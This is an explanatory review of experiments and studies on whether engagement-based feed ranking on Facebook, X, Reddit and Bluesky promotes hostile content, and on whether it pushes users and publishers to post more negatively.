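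Piccardi and colleagues' data also suggest that ranking could promote hostility indirectly. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention were hostile, so an algorithm that favours political posts in general would show many hostile ones without favouring hostility itself. If so, a platform could replace hostile political posts with moderate ones and lose little engagement.

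### Five alternative rankings for six months

Stray and colleagues ran the longest test, from September 2024 to February 2025, and changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They randomly assigned each participant to the normal rankings or to one of five alternatives.

| Alternative ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion or reasoning | No clear effect |
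| Promote constructive, demote toxic | Also moves down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | No clear effect |
| Appeal to both parties | Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest Democrats and Republicans | No clear effect |
| Add news | Inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |

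Polarization here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. On average, the alternatives reduced it by 0.027 standard deviations, which included a 1.5-point fall in the gap on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but support for political violence and empathy with the other party did not clearly change.

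Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise on X is evidence against the theory that platforms have already found the ranking that keeps people longest. Stray and colleagues conclude that a change can benefit society without hurting business. X may have been optimising for something other than time spent. In 2024 its algorithm still ranked posts higher if they were likely to get replies, and a user can reply angrily to a post and then close the app.

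The result does not conflict with the experiment that hid toxic posts, since a gain of 19 seconds is well within that experiment's margin of error for Twitter. Twitter also changed owners and changed its ranking several times between the two experiments, so they tested different algorithms.

### What the average hides

The researchers combined the results from the five alternatives, as they had planned, which gave them a better chance of detecting small effects. But only one of the five was designed to demote toxic posts, and adding news could easily make a feed more negative, so the combined results are not an estimate of how much engagement falls when negative content is removed.

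Averaging can also obscure a large effect. If one ranking cut Facebook use by 1.3 minutes a day and the other four by 0.14 minutes each, the average would still be a fall of 0.37 minutes. In Stray and colleagues' separate estimates, the ranking that appealed to both parties significantly reduced time on X, while the other four appeared to increase it.

The first two rankings in the table are the best comparison for this question because they differ only in whether they demote toxic posts. Only the ranking with demotion clearly reduced polarization, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Demotion may have helped, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

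Combining the rankings also makes the finding about user experience easy to misread. Stray and colleagues mention an increase in negative experiences in their summary, but their index combines four questions: whether people had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which could mean more bad experiences, fewer good ones or both.

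Two rankings caused most of the fall, one that added news (−0.068) and one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064). Both inserted posts from accounts that users did not follow, and the second also removed political posts. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experience, so the fall is poor evidence that people dislike less hostile feeds. Northwestern University also reports that people who used the less hostile alternative on Bluesky had a positive experience.

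Well-being did not change detectably on a standard five-question scale, which includes questions such as how often people have felt cheerful or woken up rested. Answers to a weekly question in the feed about feeling angry, sad or disgusted showed no clear effect either, but few people responded. Piccardi and colleagues did find a change in anger, perhaps because they removed nearly all the hostile posts and used questions in the feed to ask people about their feelings much more often.

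### Feeds that stayed the same on phones

All three experiments used browser extensions, which cannot alter phone apps. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but they still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. If participants did 40% of their scrolling on a computer, and the effect were proportional to the share of the feed that changed, altering the whole feed would reduce polarization by an average of about 0.07 standard deviations instead of 0.027, an effect two and a half times as large.

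The effect on time is harder to scale up. Facebook's real loss would be smaller than 22 seconds if people who found their computer feed dull switched to Facebook on their phones, and larger if they lost interest in Facebook altogether and used the phone app less too. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could check this only for Twitter, where participants wrote fewer posts from their phones after the extension hid toxic text on their computers. This is evidence against a switch to phones, but it does not show how long people spent reading.

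Volunteers who keep such an extension for months may also be unusual. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout did not differ clearly between the rankings, so the comparison between groups should be fair, but the results may not apply to people who would never install the software.

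### Ranking by users' own values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users decide what counts as a better feed. A language model labels each post with the basic values it expresses, using the same list of 19 that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. Each user sets a weight for how much they want to see of each value, and the system multiplies each value in a post by its weight and adds up the results. Engagement ranking uses a similar formula, but with predicted actions in place of values.

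In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw two unlabeled versions of their own X feed and had to say which one matched their values. The weights came from a questionnaire in the first experiment, and participants set them using controls in the second. Participants could tell the two feeds apart, though this became harder when they combined several values.

The new feeds ranked posts very differently from X's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.06, which corresponds to putting the same post first in about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

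These experiments tested whether people could recognise their values in a feed, so they do not show whether such feeds would keep people on X longer. These feeds would not necessarily be less negative either, because an angry post can express a value the user wants to see. Their main advantage is that each person can choose whether to see such posts, while a single penalty for negativity would apply to everyone.

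### Facebook's "bad for the world" tests

In November 2020, The New York Times reported that Facebook had surveyed users on whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these judgements and used it to move posts down the News Feed if users were likely to consider them bad.

In the first test, people saw less of this content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that demoted more posts, but by a smaller amount. Facebook adopted this version, which left more of the objectionable content in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent. A company spokesman replied that nearly every product decision involves tension and that Facebook had a company-wide framework for making them, to give people the best possible experience.

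The newspaper did not report how much visits fell. Facebook can detect tiny changes because it can test on millions of people, so the loss might have been smaller than those outside researchers have measured. The tests are still evidence that the strength of a demotion matters. They are also one of the few public examples of a company finding a less objectionable ranking and choosing a weaker version to protect engagement. But "bad for the world" is a broad category, and users may have applied it to false or hateful posts more than to sad ones.

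### How large is the trade-off?

Engagement fell most clearly on Facebook. Hiding toxic text for six weeks cut daily use by 79 seconds, while several gentler changes in the six-month experiment cut it by an average of 22 seconds. Competition may explain part of the difference, because people in the first experiment could move to Reddit, where toxic posts remained, while the second also changed Reddit's feed.

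It is not clear that making X's feed less negative reduces engagement. The estimates include a fall over one week, a rise over six months and a result too imprecise to show either. Time on YouTube fell by about 37 seconds a day, but the extension hid only comments there, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of recommending less distressing videos. Nobody has run a comparable public experiment on TikTok's main feed.

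Stray and colleagues estimate that most people adjust to a new ranking in about three months, so six months is long enough to capture that adjustment. It is too short to show whether a less hostile feed would stop people from quitting a platform over several years. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello points out in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects of Piccardi and colleagues' week-long treatment might fade or build up over time.

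If a platform changed everyone's feed at once, people might also write different posts. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on individual feeds miss this effect because nearly everyone else keeps posting for the old algorithm. The long-run loss of engagement could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### Could a less negative feed hide important news?

Making a feed less negative could also hide important news, depending on what the platform demotes. A penalty for unpleasant content would demote flood warnings as well as insults. The experiments mostly avoided this by targeting hostility. For example, a plain report of a bombing is very negative, but it expresses none of the eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues looked for.

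Classifiers still make mistakes, especially with quotations. They may label a news report hostile because it quotes a candidate calling for opponents to be jailed, although voters have good reason to read it. Hiding a post is riskier than demoting it, because readers who keep scrolling can still find a demoted post. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' extension hid a toxic reply in the middle of a Twitter thread, it also hid all the replies after it, including any that corrected a false claim.

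Some of Stray and colleagues' rankings show how easily well-meant rules can exclude news. The ranking that challenged stereotypes would not insert posts that its language model rated as too pessimistic, which could rule out an accurate but bleak report on a famine. From mid-November 2024, the ranking that appealed to both parties inserted only posts of national interest. It could therefore replace local news, such as a report that the council was closing a library, with a national story.

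There is little evidence that people in these experiments became less informed, but the tests were weak. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic text, the share of political posts barely changed, but the most important stories could still have been lost. Stray and colleagues asked people to judge whether five recent headlines were true and found no effect on their scores. But even the ranking that added news did not improve scores, so the test may have been too insensitive to detect a loss of news.

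A platform could reduce the risk by exempting emergency warnings, demoting posts instead of hiding them, and having people check a sample of the demoted news reports. It could also penalise abuse without penalising bad news. On present evidence, this would keep most of the measured benefits, because they came from experiments that reduced hostility or added other content, and none required hiding accurate reports of unpleasant events.

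## Does engagement ranking lead people and publishers to produce more negative content?

Engagement ranking probably leads some people to express more moral outrage, but nobody has measured how much it has changed the tone of what people and publishers post. Twitter users tend to express outrage again after their outraged posts get likes and shares, and political parties told Facebook that a ranking change had made them more negative. News headlines have also become more negative since 2000, but that trend began before ranked feeds were common.

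### How the pool itself can change

Most experiments on feeds take the available posts as given and study which ones the algorithm selects. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses a slower effect. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn which messages spread, and what they post gradually changes. This affects everyone's feed, including chronological ones. The article is a commentary about misinformation, but the argument applies equally well to negative content.

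Content can also become more negative on average without anyone learning to write more negatively. If newspapers with calm articles lose readers and close while those with angry articles grow, the average article becomes angrier even though no journalist writes differently.

As explained earlier, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one cannot reveal this change, because it affects both. Suppose that a ranked feed always has 1.2 times the pool's share of negative posts, and that over several years ranking raises the pool's share from 12% to 18%:

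| | First year | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| Negative share of the chronological feed | 12% | 18% |
| Negative share of the ranked feed | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| Effect that an experiment would find | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |

In the later year, the ranked feed is 9.6 points more negative than a chronological feed would have been if ranking had never existed, but an experiment would measure only 3.6 points of that difference.

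Experiments on individual feeds also barely change the rewards authors receive. If researchers change the feeds of one user in 10,000, an author who usually gets 500 likes would lose at most about a twentieth of a like.

Such experiments can still test whether people write differently after seeing different posts. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared over eight weeks, according to Northwestern University. But most of the people who could react to their posts were outside the experiment, so it did not test what happens when outrage brings authors a larger audience. By contrast, when researchers hid toxic text on Facebook and Twitter, participants' own posts became less toxic.

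Clementson correctly argues that mixed results on short-term persuasion are compatible with serious risks to the wider information supply. However, those results cannot confirm or refute the claim about supply. Supporting that claim requires separate evidence that authors respond to rewards and that their output has changed.

### What likes teach people

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court hearings in 2018, and the rest about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane. The researchers used a classifier to identify tweets that expressed moral outrage, then tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted how much outrage the same user expressed on their next day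 of tweeting. They adjusted for the user's followers, recent outrage and total tweeting, and for likes and shares on their other tweets.

When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from 5 to 10 likes and shares per tweet, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Someone who normally posts one outraged tweet a day would need doubled feedback every day for five to seven weeks to post one extra. The effect was weaker for people who had been tweeting for longer, possibly because they had already learned what earns likes. If so, the daily figure understates how much Twitter had changed their behaviour overall.

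The researchers repeated the analysis for negative tweets in general. In the Kavanaugh group, which was more politically engaged, the effect was about a third as large as for outrage, and in the other group there was no detectable effect. The evidence that people learn from likes is therefore much stronger for outrage than for sad or gloomy posts.

These results are correlations. A scandal that lasts two days could bring someone more likes on Monday and give them more to be angry about on Tuesday. The results were similar after adjusting for events that affected everyone on a given day, but that adjustment doesn't account for stories that matter to one user's circle and not to others.

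Two experiments, with 120 people each, used a simulated version of Twitter to test whether likes affect which tweets people choose. Participants chose 30 times between an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, and tried to earn as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people chose them more and more often. In the second, half the participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to choose those at least as readily. People seem to learn whatever an audience rewards, so they might learn to write calmly if a platform gave calm posts more exposure. The task was simpler than real life, however, because participants chose ready-made tweets and did not risk their reputations.

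Neither the tweets nor the experiments isolate the effect of ranking, because outrage can earn likes in a chronological feed too. But if a ranking algorithm doubles the audience for an outraged tweet, the author may get twice as many likes and conclude that readers want more outrage.

### Learning what seems normal

People also copy what they see others do. Before choosing tweets, participants in both experiments scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. In the first experiment, when nine of the 12 expressed outrage, participants favoured the outraged tweet in their first choice by about five to one. When all 12 were neutral, they favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to one. Nobody had received any likes at that point, so the difference came from what they had seen. After seeing the outraged feed, participants relied less on likes to decide what to post.

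Ranking could affect this kind of learning because it determines which posts people see. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of this, with 7,295 participants in a simulated social media environment. The algorithms showed too much political content that was moral, emotional and aligned with the participant's side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, and this misperception was linked to stronger intentions to post it themselves.

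The researchers controlled the algorithms but not participants' beliefs about what was normal, so the link between those beliefs and participants' intentions is less certain than the algorithms' effect on the feed. People also often fail to do what they intend. This content is also not always negative, since it could include a proud post about a party's victory.

The studies also tested a bridging algorithm, which favours posts that appeal across political divides. It reduced moral and emotional content, but participants then underestimated how normal some of it was, so a calmer feed can also mislead people.

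People can misjudge one another's anger even without ranking. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had posted, and asked other people to judge the same messages. These observers saw more outrage than the users had reported. Ranking could add to this error by showing people more posts that express outrage, though on Bluesky the engagement-based feed lowered people's estimates of toxicity before the election.

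### Two decades of headlines

*Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) covers 23 million headlines from 47 popular US news outlets between 2000 and 2019. Headlines became more negative on average, and the trend grew steeper after 2010. The share of headlines expressing fear rose by 150%, anger by 104%, sadness by 54% and disgust by 29%, while the neutral share fell by 30%. Joyful headlines became more common until 2010 and then less common.

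The direction of the trend is more reliable than these percentages. The model that labelled headlines as positive or negative matched human labels 75% of the time, close to the 80% agreement between people. The model that labelled emotions matched human labels 39% of the time, and people agreed with one another 36% of the time.

In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) found that negative headlines became more common and positive ones less common in a sample of about 40 million English-language headlines. The sample covered two decades of headlines from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia, and headlines since 2010 from news websites in 20 countries. The shift occurred at outlets of both higher and lower journalistic quality, and the increase in negative headlines was greatest at right-leaning outlets.

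Wars, terrorist attacks and a financial crisis could have made headlines more negative. But New York Times headlines became more negative in sections ranging from world news to sport, and a war is unlikely to explain the change in sports headlines. A general change in written English is also an unlikely explanation, because the titles of scientific preprints became more positive over the same period. Neither study compared headlines with a measure of how bad events were, so events could still explain part of the trend.

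Some outlets in the study, such as Breitbart and the Huffington Post, did not exist in 2000, so the sample changed over time. Rozado and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the 18 outlets that had headlines for every year. The trend remained, though it was milder for right-leaning outlets. This restriction removes one source of error, but it may also exclude part of the effect of ranking, because feeds may have helped new, more negative outlets find readers.

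Publishers' shift toward negative content was already under way in the early 2000s, before Facebook existed, so Facebook's ranking cannot have started it. An older possible cause is competition for readers. When newspapers moved online, each article had to compete separately, and cheaper publishing brought in more outlets. Ranking may have added to this pressure after 2010, but other changes in the news business at the time could have too.

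Many newsrooms test several headlines and keep the one with the most clicks, which could favour negative wording without any social media algorithm. But *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* found that the average effect of negative wording was zero in the tests it analysed, so such testing is a weak explanation for a rise in negativity across so many outlets. Even at Upworthy, where negative words did increase clicks, a typical headline got only about 52 clicks in a test, so a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equally good one only about 55% of the time. Editors could still have learned to favour negative wording from a few memorable successes.

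Nickl and colleagues say they cannot tell which mechanism caused the change, because they use the year of publication as a proxy for new technology, lower costs and fiercer competition together. Their account of Upworthy suggests that ranking can affect which publishers thrive. The site's stories were all over Facebook in 2013, when the algorithm favoured clicks, and became less visible after Facebook gave more weight to other kinds of engagement. But this example is about headlines that provoke curiosity, which need not be negative.

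Feeds may also matter less to publishers than public debate implies. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* cites figures from August 2018 for a network of more than 2,500 websites. Social media supplied 13% of their traffic, compared with 23% from search engines and 56% from direct visits or links within the sites. A newspaper with this mix would gain little from a headline that did well on Facebook but put off its regular readers.

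### After Facebook's 2018 change

A ranking change on a known date is a better test than a 20-year trend. The Shorenstein Center's *Facebook Friends?* recounts that when Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, it warned publishers that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most distribution. Publishers could therefore learn of the new incentive from Facebook's warning rather than by trial and error.

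Some publishers and political parties soon complained about Facebook's ranking change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

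These are unusually direct accounts of publishers and parties changing their output in response to ranking. But BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, which gave Peretti a reason to criticise the new algorithm, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may prefer to blame Facebook. The researchers reported what parties told them and did not test it.

An independent analysis of Polish parties' posts only partly supports this account. The Washington Post (2021) reports that negative messages became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. The changes in what the parties posted fit less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, seems to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. However, the analysis covered only official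 pages, and parties may have posted their attacks on unofficial ones. The party that reported the shift to 80% was also unnamed, so it may not have been either of these two.

Data on news publishers are similarly mixed. The Reuters Institute report examined 12 European newspapers and broadcasters and found that their Facebook interactions fell by an average of 9% after the change. Le Monde lost almost a third, while The Times gained. Outlets that became more active on Facebook tended to lose less, so a publisher could respond by posting more without making its posts angrier. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports that articles on divisive topics had gained engagement, but Facebook could have shown these articles to more people without publishers producing more of them.

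Studies of other ranking changes also conflict. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) compares posts with a forecast of what would have happened without each change. It concludes that Pages produced more political posts, both in number and as a share of their output, after Facebook began to favour friends and family in June 2016. But a US presidential campaign was under way at the time, and political posts are not always negative. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) finds that Facebook's demotion of news greatly reduced the attention it received but did not affect the number of news posts. Publishers had little reason to stop posting links, since doing so takes almost no effort, and their tone could have changed even though they did not post less.

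### How to identify the effect

Facebook's 2018 change reached everyone at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports on researchers who faced this problem. They found a shift in engagement with local US parties' posts but said they could not establish its cause without access to the algorithm.

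A change that reaches some countries earlier than others would solve much of this problem. Researchers could compare how the tone of new posts changes in each group:

effect = (early countries after − early countries before) − (late countries after − late countries before)

If the negative share of new posts rises from 20% to 26% in the early countries and from 19% to 22% in the late ones, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. This assumes both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The estimate would be biased if, for example, an election took place only in the early countries, or if authors in the late countries heard about the change and adapted in advance.

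Facebook has already made changes of this kind for some countries and topics. Hagey and Horwitz report that by April 2020 it was reducing the weight of predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. In spring 2020 it did the same for posts about health and civic matters. In both cases, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the change, because Facebook did not choose the countries at random and the pandemic changed what people wrote about health that spring.

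A platform could avoid this by choosing at random which countries go first, though it would need many countries for a precise result. It could also randomise by creator. For example, it could give replies less weight for all viewers when ranking posts by 5,000 creators, then compare what those creators write six months later with what 5,000 others write. This would test whether creators learn from rewards, which experiments on individual viewers cannot do. The comparison would probably underestimate the full effect, because creators in the two groups could imitate one another.

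In any of these designs, researchers should analyse established authors separately from those who join or leave, to distinguish learning from changes in who posts. To study publishers, they could also compare an outlet's Facebook posts with the headlines in its email newsletter. A war would make both more negative, while a change to Facebook's ranking should mainly affect the Facebook posts, especially at outlets that get much of their traffic from the platform.
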